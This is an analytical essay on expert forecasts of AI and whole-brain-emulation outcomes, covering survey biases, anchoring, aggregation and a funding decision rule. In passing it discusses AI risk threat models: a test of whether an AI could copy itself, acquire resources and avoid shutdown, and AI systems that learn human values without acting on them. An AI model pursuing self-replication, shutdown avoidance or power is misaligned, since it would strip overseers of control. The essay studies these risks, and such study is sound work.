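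Rosenberg and colleagues think the disagreement is unlikely to have come from misunderstanding or lack of effort, since participants could describe each other's arguments well. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

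The gap narrowed when the two groups were asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low human well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, though an outsider who saw only the figures of 0.12% and 20% might think they regarded AI as safe.

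The team asked participants to find questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would take such a finding as a demonstration of danger, and the concerned group would be somewhat reassured if no one had made it by then. But on average, learning the answer would reduce a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

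Much of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as good evidence. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for less intelligent ones. Rating people's knowledge of AI wouldn't settle which starting point is better.

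Participants also said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. That is sensible if the peers have good reasons, but it also means that members of a group may hold the same view partly because the others do, which is another source of shared errors.

### Which comes first, concern or expertise?

Part of the experts' concern could come from how people choose careers. Someone who thinks a danger is negligible is unlikely to spend years studying it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 computer science students think an AI catastrophe is likely and the other 900 don't. If 50 of the first group and 30 of the second go on to study AI risk, and nobody learns anything or changes their mind, about 63% of the new specialists will think a catastrophe is likely, compared with 10% of the original students.

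Hope can have the same effect, because people who expect brain emulation to go well have more reason to work on it. Giving extra weight to those who know most about emulation may therefore favor its enthusiasts. Equally knowledgeable critics may be hard to find, because they would probably have chosen another subject.

The opposite explanation is that learning about AI risk makes people more concerned because the arguments are good. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Both explanations predict this result, and a survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between them.

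*Roots of Disagreement* partly tests whether exposure to the arguments alone creates concern. The sceptics read material chosen by people who took the risk seriously and could question outside experts, yet their median hardly moved, which suggests that exposure alone is not enough. However, the team had chosen these people because they held low estimates after months in the earlier tournament, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. A better test would follow newcomers from before they encountered the subject and record their opinions and why some left.

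Personal motives may also influence forecasts. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader argued that AI safety researchers have more at stake, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. Another reader thought the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it would happen, while the other side can point to the historical record.

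The experts may still be right, since a person may enter a field because they noticed a real problem before others did. Superforecasters were also selected. They earned the title mostly on questions about world politics, in one large project where questions lasted 214 days on average. Such questions may favour people who expect things to stay much as they are, a habit that would help on most short questions but could fail badly on a rare, large change.

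### The case for giving experts more weight

Burgman and colleagues acknowledge that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople do, and that judgement improves with experience in physics and weather forecasting, where people quickly see their mistakes. The tournament's experts also did far better than the public sample. People with no knowledge of brains or computers would give poor estimates for any of the three pathways.

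Experts also did better than superforecasters on the AI results described above. On average, they gave the actual outcomes about 2.5 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and a sensible ratio is much nearer 2.5 to 1. This is still some reason to prefer AI experts' forecasts of how fast AI will advance.

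It is less clear how much this should affect estimates of catastrophe. In *Roots of Disagreement*, progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux for either side, meaning that learning about it would do little to change their estimates. Someone can be right that machines will soon win mathematics prizes and wrong about whether people will keep control of them. A funder could reasonably rely more on AI researchers for when de novo AI will arrive without giving them the same extra weight on whether the result will be good.

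There is also little evidence on how well generalists forecast long-range questions. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most of the research on forecasting by judgement covers political questions no more than two years ahead. A study by Philip Tetlock and others looked at periods of up to 25 years and found that experts beat a simple extrapolation from past rates on some types of question, though their long-range forecasts were much less accurate than those for two years ahead. So specialists' long-range judgement can have some value, but no comparable record shows that superforecasters keep their advantage on technical questions decades ahead.

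The tournament's next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%.

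## Which design flaws distort a group estimate?

Even good forecasters can produce a misleading group estimate if the organisers ask their questions badly. Salamon and Muehlhauser admitted that the 2011 elicitation had shortcomings, but it is unconfirmed which ones they meant. Seven common flaws could have affected it. Any claim that the workshop had one of them is an inference from scattered facts about the procedure and from readers' questions, and the inference is stronger for some flaws than for others.

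### An undefined good outcome

If organisers don't define a good outcome, participants may answer different questions. Suppose two people agree that de novo AI has a 10% chance of full success, a 25% chance of partial success and a 65% chance of failure. If one counts only full success as a good outcome and the other also counts partial success, they will answer 10% and 35%. The average is 22.5%, which neither person believes is the chance of full success or of at least partial success.

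A vague definition can also reverse the order of the pathways, as in these invented figures.

| | Full success | Partial success | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| WBE comes first | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| De novo AI comes first | 14% | 30% | 44% |

Someone who counts only full success would want brain emulation to come first, while someone who also counts partial success would want de novo AI to. The definition of success can affect real answers just as much. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a chance of success that more than doubles if outcomes that are merely good on balance also count.

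After the workshop, Wei Dai asked in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* whether the group's 14% for de novo AI included partial wins. One of his examples was an AI that fills the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel pleasure and do nothing else. Another was an "instrumentally friendly" AI, a term that suggests it would treat people well only because that served its other goals. His question shows that the published figure was unclear to a well-informed reader. It is unconfirmed whether participants had a fuller definition.

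Decision analysts test a question by imagining someone who knows the whole future. If that person would still have to ask what the words mean, the question needs rewriting. "Will there be a win?" fails this test, while the definition of extinction that McCaslin and colleagues used, a population below 5,000, comes close to passing. Organisers who can't agree on how good an outcome must be to count as a success can ask for the probability of each grade of outcome. Readers can then add up the probabilities of the grades they consider good.

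### Who took part

If people who share an outlook are more likely to attend, the group's average moves towards that outlook.

The 2011 participants came largely from one organisation. Muehlhauser later wrote that most of the Singularity Institute and a few others had discussed the question for more than ten hours, apparently at the workshop. A reader who looked into the participants could find no academic neuroscientists among them. This could matter because the workshop had to judge whether brain-emulation research would lead to neuromorphic AI. A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute said his impression was that people who knew the most neurobiology generally thought it harder to get neuromorphic AI from partial emulation, and those who knew the least thought it easiest. If that impression was right, a panel without neuroscientists would tend to overestimate the danger that led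 many people to oppose WBE research.

The same researcher estimated that his own institute had a weak consensus in favour of WBE, whereas the workshop leaned weakly against it. The two organisations worked closely together and had read much the same arguments, yet they leaned in opposite directions. This suggests that a different guest list could easily have changed the workshop's result.

Caviola and Saad are more open about this problem. They warn that their digital minds survey probably overrepresents people who take the subject seriously, and they say they didn't aim to represent the full range of expert opinion. Also, only two of the 67 participants said they worked in industry, even though participants widely expected companies to lead the development of digital minds. Caviola and Saad particularly emphasize the participants' written reasons, which can be useful even if the sample is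 skewed.

People who don't answer a questionnaire add further uncertainty. Sandberg and Bostrom's poll at the Oxford conference had a response rate of about 41%. Suppose 60% of respondents to a poll with that response rate favoured faster work on WBE. Support among everyone asked would be only 25% if all the nonrespondents were opposed, and 84% if they all agreed. The truth is probably nowhere near either extreme, but we can't rule them out from the answers alone.

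Organisers can reduce the problem by deciding which fields and viewpoints they need before inviting anyone, and by publishing each group's answers separately. Random sampling can't remove it, because nobody has a list of the people who understand what superintelligence would do.

### Discussion before anyone writes an estimate down

People who hear others' estimates tend to move towards them. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes people who do this because they think the others know more from those who do it because they feel uncomfortable disagreeing with a group.

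In an experiment published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked students factual questions over several rounds and let some of them see other people's answers in between. The answers drew closer together and the students became more confident, but the group's collective answer hardly improved. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the result as answers clustering more tightly around the same wrong value, which people can mistake for agreement on the truth.

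Suppose the truth is 40 and three people guess 20, 50 and 80. Their average is 50, which is 10 too high. If each of them moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 35, 50 and 65, and the average is still 10 too high. If they move further, to 44, 50 and 56, the truth lies outside the range of guesses.

The individuals have nevertheless become more accurate. For any set of guesses,

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average + variance of the guesses.

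In the example, this is 700 = 100 + 600 at the start and 250 = 100 + 150 after everyone has moved halfway. The entire gain comes from the smaller variance. Discussion can therefore make participants' answers more accurate on average without improving the figure the organisers will publish.

This affects how to interpret the experiments that favour discussion. In a guessing game described in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated a proportion three times and influenced one another between rounds. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. Some or all of that gain could be convergence. The same could be true of the workshops of Burgman and colleagues, where individual accuracy also rose, but their participants exchanged reasons and clarified what the questions meant, which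 can correct the average as well.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that whether social influence helps depends on the combination of how much a few people dominate the exchange and how the initial estimates were distributed. An organiser who doesn't know the initial estimates therefore can't tell whether a dominant speaker helped or harmed the group's estimate.

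The 2011 participants discussed the question at length, but it is unconfirmed whether they wrote down any probabilities beforehand. If they didn't, weighting by perceived expertise would have made the distortion worse. In the earlier example, Ana, Luis and Mei had estimates of 10%, 30% and 70% and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If Luis and Mei admire Ana and move halfway towards her answer, to 20% and 40%, the weighted average falls from 28% to 19%. Ana's original opinion then has 75% of the weight, because it also counts through the people she persuaded.

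The usual remedy is to have people estimate privately, discuss, and then estimate privately again. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, describe two protocols of this kind. The research organisation RAND developed the older one, the Delphi technique, in the 1950s. Experts answer questions, and a facilitator sends round an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Those with extreme answers have to justify them. Everyone may then revise their answers, and the process can repeat, ideally until the group converges.

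In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), participants argue with one another directly, then submit final estimates anonymously, and the organisers average these rather than seek consensus. A third protocol, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), also starts with private judgements. After a discussion led by a facilitator, the group tries to agree on what an impartial observer who had heard all of it would reasonably believe.

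None of these protocols fully prevents conformity. Beard and colleagues note that participants may adjust their answers to avoid upsetting an emerging agreement. Discussion can also polarise participants if they begin to identify with opposing camps, such as their own disciplines. But because the organisers have both sets of estimates, they can see how far people moved and ask why. They could also give extra weight to those who held firm, on the theory that confident people are often well informed, though some people hold firm out of stubbornness.

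### Wording and anchors

Two descriptions of nearly the same event can bring different scenarios to mind and so get different probabilities. The AI Impacts surveys provide good evidence of this because the researchers assigned the wordings at random, so the groups given each version should have been alike on average.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about machines outperforming people at every task and others about every occupation. The first group's date was 2047, and the second group's was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so there is no obvious reason for the second date to be 69 years later. Respondents who gave the probability for a fixed year, such as 20 years ahead, also tended to imply later dates than those who gave the year for a fixed probability, such as 50%.

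The surveys also varied the wording of a question about catastrophe. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. When the question specified that the cause would be human inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but the added detail probably made it easier to imagine.

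A number can distort answers in the same way as a phrase, and psychologists call such a number an anchor. In an experiment from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel before asking people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

Exactly what the 2011 participants read or heard before they answered is unconfirmed, so the influences described here are only possible ones. The published label for one pathway was "de novo AI (Friendly AI or not)". If participants saw that label, it reminded them of unfriendly AI as they answered, and perhaps nothing comparable reminded them of how an emulation might go wrong. The first estimate spoken aloud could have anchored the others, and each person's answer for the first pathway could have anchored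 their answer for the next.

A large survey can average the answers to several wordings of a question, as AI Impacts does, and publish the differences. A workshop is usually too small for that. If individual estimates vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of about 9 points, so the organisers would probably miss any wording effect much smaller than 18 points. They would do better to ask each person both versions, some time apart, and then discuss any contradictions. They can also vary the order of the pathways between questionnaires with no downside.

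### The pull of equal shares

When people divide 100% among listed options, they tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described this effect, called partition dependence, in 2005. With three named pathways, it moves each answer towards one third.

One can model the effect as a weighted average of the person's real belief and the equal share. Let *b* be the belief, *n* the number of options and *k* the strength of the pull:

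stated probability = *k*/*n* + (1 − *k*)*b*.

Suppose someone actually believes that WBE has a 5% chance of coming first, and *k* is 0.4. If the questionnaire lists WBE, neuromorphic AI and de novo AI, the person will say about 16%. If it lists only "WBE" and "something else", they will say 23%. If it splits de novo AI into language models and other designs, making four options, they will say 13%. The choice of options alone could therefore move the estimate by 10 points.

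The Oxford poll on the first machine intelligence split 8, 12 and 12. Random choices would often produce a split about this even, but disagreement among well-informed people could too. It is unconfirmed whether the 2011 participants divided 100% among the three pathways when considering which would come first.

The estimates of a good outcome have the same weakness. A question that offers only "win" and "no win" pulls answers towards 50%. If the workshop used such a question and participants gave 50% a modest weight of 0.2 in their answers, their reported average of 14% would reflect an average belief of 5%. Müller and Bostrom offered five grades of outcome, which would pull each answer towards 20%. Their respondents' averages all lay between 13% and 28%. This could mean that respondents were very unsure, or that many had little opinion and stayed close to an even split.

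Forecasters can resist the pull towards an even split between the options. Metaculus's question about emulation allows only yes or no, yet the combined estimate is about 1%, far from one half. Another Metaculus question, on whether mind uploading will happen before AGI, also stood at 1%. Those forecasters have had practice with unlikely events and expect the site to score their forecasts. Organisers who work with less experienced people can ask about the same pathway under two or more lists of options and compare the answers. If the estimate for WBE changes whenever the list does, readers shouldn't rely much on any one version.

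### An average that hides the spread

Groups with very different opinions can produce the same average. Here are two invented panels of ten people each, who estimated the chance of a win if de novo AI comes first.

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates (%) | 12, 12, 13, 14, 14, 14, 14, 15, 16, 16 | 2 from eight people, 62 from two people |
| Mean | 14% | 14% |
| Median | 14% | 2% |

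Suppose all 20 people put the chance of a win after WBE at 20%. Everyone on the first panel then thinks WBE should come first, and it matters little whose estimate for de novo AI is right. On the second panel, eight people think WBE is better by 18 points and two think it is worse by 42. A funder with the second panel should try to find out what the two optimists about de novo AI know before spending anything on emulation. If a report gave only the means, both panels would appear to prefer WBE by 6 points.

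The second panel's average is also fragile because the panel is small. Without one optimistic member, the mean would have been about 9%. If we treat each panel as a sample from a larger group of similar people, the standard error is about 8 percentage points for the second and less than half a point for the first.

Long tails of this kind are common. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, people answered 32 factual questions before they knew anyone else's answer. Typically, many answers were fairly close together and a few were enormous, so the mean depended heavily on those few. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, but a single answer of 60% has the same effect when most people say 1% or 2%.

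Medians avoid this problem, but Beard and colleagues point out that multiplying the median answers to two questions can give a result quite unlike the median of the products of each person's own two answers. Suppose three people each estimate the chance that WBE comes first and the chance of a win if it does.

| | WBE comes first | Win if it does | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 10% | 9% |
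| Second person | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Third person | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, but the median of the individual products is 9%. Organisers should therefore multiply each person's two estimates before summarising the group.

It is unconfirmed which kind of panel produced the workshop's 14%. The simplest remedy is to publish every answer anonymously, which takes one line for a panel of ten. Organisers can also test how stable the answers are. Beard and colleagues describe a study of future sea-level rise in which Bamber and Aspinall asked experts for the same estimate twice, two years apart, without letting them look up their first answer. If an expert's number changes a lot, it may have been little more than a guess, or the expert may have learned something since, so organisers also have to ask for the reasons.

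### Estimates that nobody can score

Nobody can score an estimate for a pathway that didn't come first. Without scores, participants never discover their mistakes and lose nothing by being overconfident. They may also choose a number for the impression it makes, for example to show loyalty to colleagues or alarm a funder. This flaw certainly applied in 2011, and no choice of words or participants would have removed it.

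Test questions on related subjects can't fully make up for this. Reciprocal scoring is a more direct attempt to reward careful answers to the unanswerable question itself. The organisers put skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. Each person gives an estimate, and the organisers reward them according to how close it is to the median of the other group. A simple penalty is

(own estimate − other group's median)².

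Reciprocal scoring relies on the idea that another group with equal skill and the same evidence will probably end up near the answer the evidence supports. To predict that group's answer, a forecaster has to think carefully about the evidence. Forecasters who know they tend to be pessimistic have a reason to correct for it, since the other group won't share their temperament. In 2021, Ezra Karger and others tested the method on questions whose answers later became known, and forecasts made under it were about as accurate as those made under ordinary scoring.

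Critics object that scoring experts by how close they come to the other group's median rewards conformity. Suppose Ana believes the chance of a win after WBE is 30%, partly because of unpublished experiments in her laboratory, and expects the other group's median to be 20%. If she is right about the other group, she gets a penalty of 10², or 100, for reporting 30% and none for reporting 20%. The rule therefore rewards her for leaving out evidence that only she has. A well-known estimate creates a similar problem. If everyone has read that the 2011 workshop arrived at 14%, then 14% is a safe guess about what others will say, whatever the evidence, even if the groups are kept apart.

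*Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* provides some experimental support for the worry, though it didn't test reciprocal scoring. People can also misjudge what their colleagues believe. The AI experts in the digital minds survey guessed their own group's median far too low. Reciprocal scoring would have given many of them a reason to report a number they didn't believe, and the group's median would have fallen.

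The success on questions with known answers is only partly reassuring here. Forecasters could answer those questions by drawing on past cases, and most skilled people would have chosen the same ones. Judgements about pathways to superintelligence depend much more on theory, and two isolated groups with the same favourite theory would agree whether or not it was true. In work on existential risk, Karger and colleagues treat the incentive to report truthfully as a separate challenge from writing good questions and recruiting the right people. A partial solution is to ask each person for their own belief and their prediction of the other group's median, and to reward only the prediction. Ana could then report her 30% without being penalised, though she would not be rewarded for getting it right.

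### The case for structured elicitation

In a chapter first published in 2020, Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on existential hazards. The figures in 45% of these sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They then rated the available methods on how well they use limited evidence (rigour), how well they handle uncertainty, whether a small research group could manage them (accessibility), and whether their results help with decisions (utility). The ratings below cover the methods closest to the 2011 exercise and two kinds of model that break a risk into parts.

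| | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey with a simple average or median | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted average | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi or IDEA | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction market | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
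| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian network | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |

A Bayesian network is like a fault tree except that its parts can depend on one another. An analyst could use one to account for the possibility, for example, that governments spend heavily on brain science in worlds where WBE comes first. The analyst has to supply a probability for every such link, and when evidence is scarce, those probabilities also come from opinion.

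The weighted average, which the 2011 workshop used, does worse than an ordinary survey on two of the four criteria and no better on the other two. Beard and colleagues doubt that performance-based weights suit unprecedented catastrophes, and they think weights based on peer ratings often mean little, especially for existential risk. The ratings in the table are the informal judgements of a few evaluators who didn't always agree, so the difference between "medium" and "low/medium" isn't very meaningful.

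They favor structured elicitation because it brings in knowledge from several disciplines, obliges people to give reasons and lets them revise. One of their examples shows what a good interviewer can add. David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and many refused to accept that this could happen. He asked what fundamental reason ruled it out, then had them describe the properties such a disease would need. He eventually got useful answers with a reasonable degree of agreement. One specialist still called it impossible, but now gave a reason that others could examine, namely that public health measures would always be enough to stop it.

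In this example, Manheim may have helped the specialists think or talked them into his own view, and the final answers would look the same either way. An interviewer at the 2011 workshop would also have had opinions about WBE, which could have swayed the participants' estimates. Recording each person's estimate before the interview would show how far it moved, and a second interviewer with the opposite opinion would show how much of that change was due to the questioning.

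A structured procedure can't supply knowledge that nobody has. Bamber and Aspinall's experts on sea level remained extremely uncertain after a careful procedure, even though they had ice sheets to measure. Beard and colleagues mention the risk analyst Granger Morgan's warning against using subjective opinion for highly ambiguous phenomena on which there may be no reliable expertise. The long-run outcome of a machine that doesn't exist yet could well be such a phenomenon. Structured argument didn't bring the two sides together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament either, but unlike the 2011 workshop, the tournament produced a published record of who believed what and why.

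Beard and colleagues also recommend copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses one set of terms for how likely something is and another for confidence in that judgement. They suspect that researchers on existential risk seldom do this because admitting uncertainty makes an estimate less impressive. The workshop could have followed this practice by reporting a 14% chance of a win after de novo AI, with very low confidence.

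## Can estimates for each pathway tell us which research to speed up?

Even if estimates like the workshop's favour WBE, they can count against WBE research, because the research might mostly help people build neuromorphic AI. A funder therefore needs to know how speeding up WBE research would change the order in which the technologies arrive, as well as how good each outcome would be. Recent evidence on brain emulation suggests that speeding it up now would change the order very little.

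### A rule for a small push

Let *W*, *N* and *D* be the chances of a good outcome if WBE, neuromorphic AI or de novo AI comes first. Suppose extra spending on brain research lowers the chance that de novo AI comes first by a small amount, ε. A share *s* of that probability goes to WBE and the rest goes to neuromorphic AI. The overall chance of a good outcome then changes by

ε[*sW* + (1 − *s*)*N* − *D*].

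The push helps only if *sW* + (1 − *s*)*N* is greater than *D*. When *W* is greater than *N*, this is the same as

*s* > (*D* − *N*) / (*W* − *N*).

The workshop's estimate of *D* was 14%. Its estimates of *W* and *N* are unconfirmed, so this example uses invented values of 30% and 5%. With these values, *s* must exceed 9/25, or 36%. The table assumes that ε is 2 percentage points.

| Share *s* that goes to WBE | *sW* + (1 − *s*)*N* | Change in the overall chance of a good outcome |
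|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | −0.08 points |
| 36% | 14% | 0 |
| 50% | 17.5% | +0.07 points |
| 100% | 30% | +0.32 points |

A funder could believe that WBE is more than twice as likely as de novo AI to go well and still have good reason to oppose brain research, if only 20% of the displaced probability would go to WBE. This depends on *N* being lower than *D*. If *W* and *N* were both higher than *D*, speeding up brain research would help at any value of *s*.

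Eth supports speeding up WBE only if doing so makes neuromorphic AI no more likely to come first. This condition is stricter than the rule, which in this example would let neuromorphic AI take almost 64% of the displaced probability. But it is easier to apply because it doesn't require exact values for *N* or *s*. If *W* is the highest of the three estimates, any push that meets the condition raises the overall chance of a good outcome.

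Passing the test shows only that a push is better than doing nothing. In an early forum discussion, a commenter who had given a talk on emulation at the Future of Humanity Institute said that people there and at the Singularity Institute agreed it would probably be better to have WBE first. He was much less sure that speeding it up was the best use of extra effort. The same money might do more good funding AI safety research.

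### How weights can reverse the answer

Suppose two participants agree that 40% of the displaced probability would go to WBE but disagree about the outcomes. The last column is *sW* + (1 − *s*)*N* − *D*, so a push helps if this value is positive.

| | *W* | *N* | *D* | Advantage of a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First participant | 40% | 8% | 12% | +8.8 points |
| Second participant | 20% | 2% | 16% | −6.8 points |
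| Average with equal weights | 30% | 5% | 14% | +1.0 |
| Average with 0.4 on the first | 28% | 4.4% | 14.4% | −0.6 |
| Average with 0.6 on the first | 32% | 5.6% | 13.6% | +2.6 |

The answer changes when the first participant's weight drops below about 0.44. If the organisers weighted participants in proportion to their expertise ratings, a rating of 6 out of 10 for the first and 7 for the second would favour the push, but lowering the first rating to 5 would reverse the result. In experiments by Burgman and colleagues, ratings predicted accuracy so weakly that a one-point difference shouldn't settle a funding decision.

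Participants may also disagree about *s*. Suppose the first now says 20% and the second says 60%. Averaging all their inputs and then applying the rule still gives an advantage of 1 point. But the first participant's own figures imply an advantage of 2.4 points, and the second's imply a disadvantage of 3.2. The average of those two results is a disadvantage of 0.4. As with the figures for Bostrom and Goertzel, the answer depends on whether the organisers average before or after applying the rule.

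### The cost of arriving sooner

The workshop's participants decided against speeding up WBE research mainly because it would bring superintelligence sooner. To include this in the rule, let *c* be the number of percentage points by which an earlier arrival lowers the overall chance of a good outcome. The push then helps only if

ε[*sW* + (1 − *s*)*N* − *D*] > *c*.

If each year of lost preparation lowers the chance of a good outcome by 1 percentage point and the push makes the first machine arrive a month sooner, *c* is about 0.08 points. With ε still at 2 points, *s* must exceed about 53% instead of 36%.

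A smaller budget doesn't avoid the problem, because it reduces ε as well as *c*. The 2026 LessWrong memo on emulation includes an estimate that spending $100 million on WBE before AGI would bring AI forward by roughly a day. At a loss of 1 point a year, a day loses about 0.003 points. If the same money shifted only 0.01 percentage points of the chance of coming first, the push would do more harm than good even if all of that probability went to WBE, because the gain would be about 0.0016 points, roughly half the loss.

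Some people would count an earlier arrival as a benefit. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, notes that people alive today might die before advanced technology could save them. Someone who cares mostly about people now living might therefore accept a somewhat lower chance of a good long-run outcome in exchange for an earlier arrival.

### Why a conditional estimate is not the effect of a push

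The rule is only as reliable as the values of *W*, *N* and *D*, and participants' conditional estimates may be the wrong values to use. If AI proved hard enough for WBE to come first, people would have had longer to prepare, so the outcome might be better even if emulation did nothing to improve it.

This invented example leaves out neuromorphic AI for simplicity. In it, a participant thinks AI is equally likely to turn out easy or hard.

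| | AI is easy | AI is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that WBE comes first | 2% | 40% |
| Chance of a good outcome if WBE comes first | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of a good outcome if de novo AI comes first | 5% | 30% |

WBE comes first in 21% of cases (1% where AI is easy and 20% where it is hard), so the participant's estimate for WBE is (1 × 5% + 20 × 30%) / 21, or about 29%. De novo AI comes first in the other 79% (49% where AI is easy and 30% where it is hard), so the estimate for de novo AI is (49 × 5% + 30 × 30%) / 79, or about 14%.

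This participant believes that the order of arrival makes no difference, but an organiser who saw only 29% and 14% would think they strongly preferred WBE. Funding WBE might change which machine arrives first, but it wouldn't make AI harder to build or give people the extra years.

The rule should use the chances of a good outcome in the cases where speeding up research would change which pathway comes first. These are mostly cases where the pathways would otherwise arrive at about the same time. If AI is easy, no likely budget will make WBE come first, and if AI is extremely hard, WBE may come first without help.

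If WBE would come first mainly because rival governments were racing to copy brains, an estimate based on those worlds might instead be too pessimistic about a careful project. A worldwide ban on advanced AI could make the estimate too optimistic, because WBE might then come first in a world with unusually good international cooperation. That cooperation would also improve the odds for de novo AI once the ban ended.

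### Would emulations make later AI safer?

As Eth presents it, Bostrom's main objection to developing WBE first is that people would still face a second dangerous transition, to de novo AI, which would eventually be more powerful than emulations. If de novo AI came first, emulations might follow, but they would add little risk because more powerful machines would already exist.

*W* is the product of *a*, the chance of getting safely through the arrival of emulations, and *b*, the chance that the later move to more powerful AI goes well. If *a* is 80%, *b* has to be above 17.5% for *W* to exceed a *D* of 14%, and has to be 37.5% for *W* to reach 30%. Someone who gives WBE 30% is therefore claiming that emulations would more than double the chance of a safe transition to de novo AI.

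Salamon gave three reasons to expect such an improvement. People already know a good deal about human psychology, so they could choose suitable candidates for emulation and design institutions that give emulations good reasons to cooperate. Fast emulations running in many copies could monitor later, less humanlike AI more easily than people could. They would also increase the amount of careful thought available relative to computing power, which would favour designing AI from a deep theoretical understanding over running poorly understood designs on enormous amounts of hardware.

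Eth adds that AI could learn human values from emulations, which could give it feedback much faster than ordinary people could. He expects society to choose relatively ethical people for the first emulations, partly because the choice would attract so much public debate. But if emulations became cheap labour, as Robin Hanson forecasts, the market would select for profitable workers instead. Hanson expects those workers to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today. Eth notes that an emulation economy would also be more competitive, so firms racing to build de novo AI might treat safety precautions as a luxury.

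Emulation could instead give one group enough of a lead to avoid a race. According to *Superintelligence 27*, the group ahead in emulation might be able to develop AI with little interference from others. The summary concludes that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but its effect on the combined risk of both transitions is unclear.

Many of these benefits depend on emulations running fast, and recent estimates of their speed are much lower than Hanson's. In the LessWrong memo, one emulation needs the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of AI chip, and costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. It runs at up to about five times human speed, compared with a thousand times in Hanson's estimate. The memo's figures are rough calculations made with help from an AI system, and better hardware or simpler models of neurons could change them. But anyone who still assumes vast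 amounts of subjective time has to explain where the computing power would come from.

Choosing a trustworthy person to emulate also helps only if the emulation copies that person accurately. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many brains. If so, nobody could choose a trusted person and expect the emulation to share that person's character. A generic emulation might still have ordinary human motives, but that is a weaker reason for confidence than having known the person for decades.

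Small errors could matter as well. Eth argues that minor errors may be tolerable because brains withstand small disturbances, but the LessWrong memo distinguishes moment-to-moment signalling from the slower rules by which experience changes the brain. Signalling seems robust, since people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak. The learning rules may be more fragile, because drugs, hormones and lack of sleep all affect memory or mood. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might seem normal for an hour but gradually become a different person, in which case psychiatric screening at the start wouldn't be enough.

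The case for a low *D* has changed too. In 2017, Eth called explicitly specifying values such as fairness for a machine a Herculean task. Language models have since learned a great deal about human values from text, which removes much of the need to write them down. But a system that has learned about these values may not act on them. That is still a reason to worry about de novo AI, but it is a different problem from the one Eth described, so estimates of *D* from before these models may need revising.

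### Neuromorphic AI and technology spillover

Technology spillover is progress toward one pathway that also advances another. Bostrom expects work on emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before anyone managed a faithful copy of a person, so he thinks it might be better to promote de novo AI even if WBE is safer. In terms of the rule, he is worried that *s* is small and *N* is low.

Eth explains the low *N* with a graph of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. As similarity increases, messiness lowers safety until the machine is close enough to a person to already have human values. The curve is J-shaped, with de novo AI on the left at moderate safety, neuromorphic AI in the dip, and WBE at the high end on the right.

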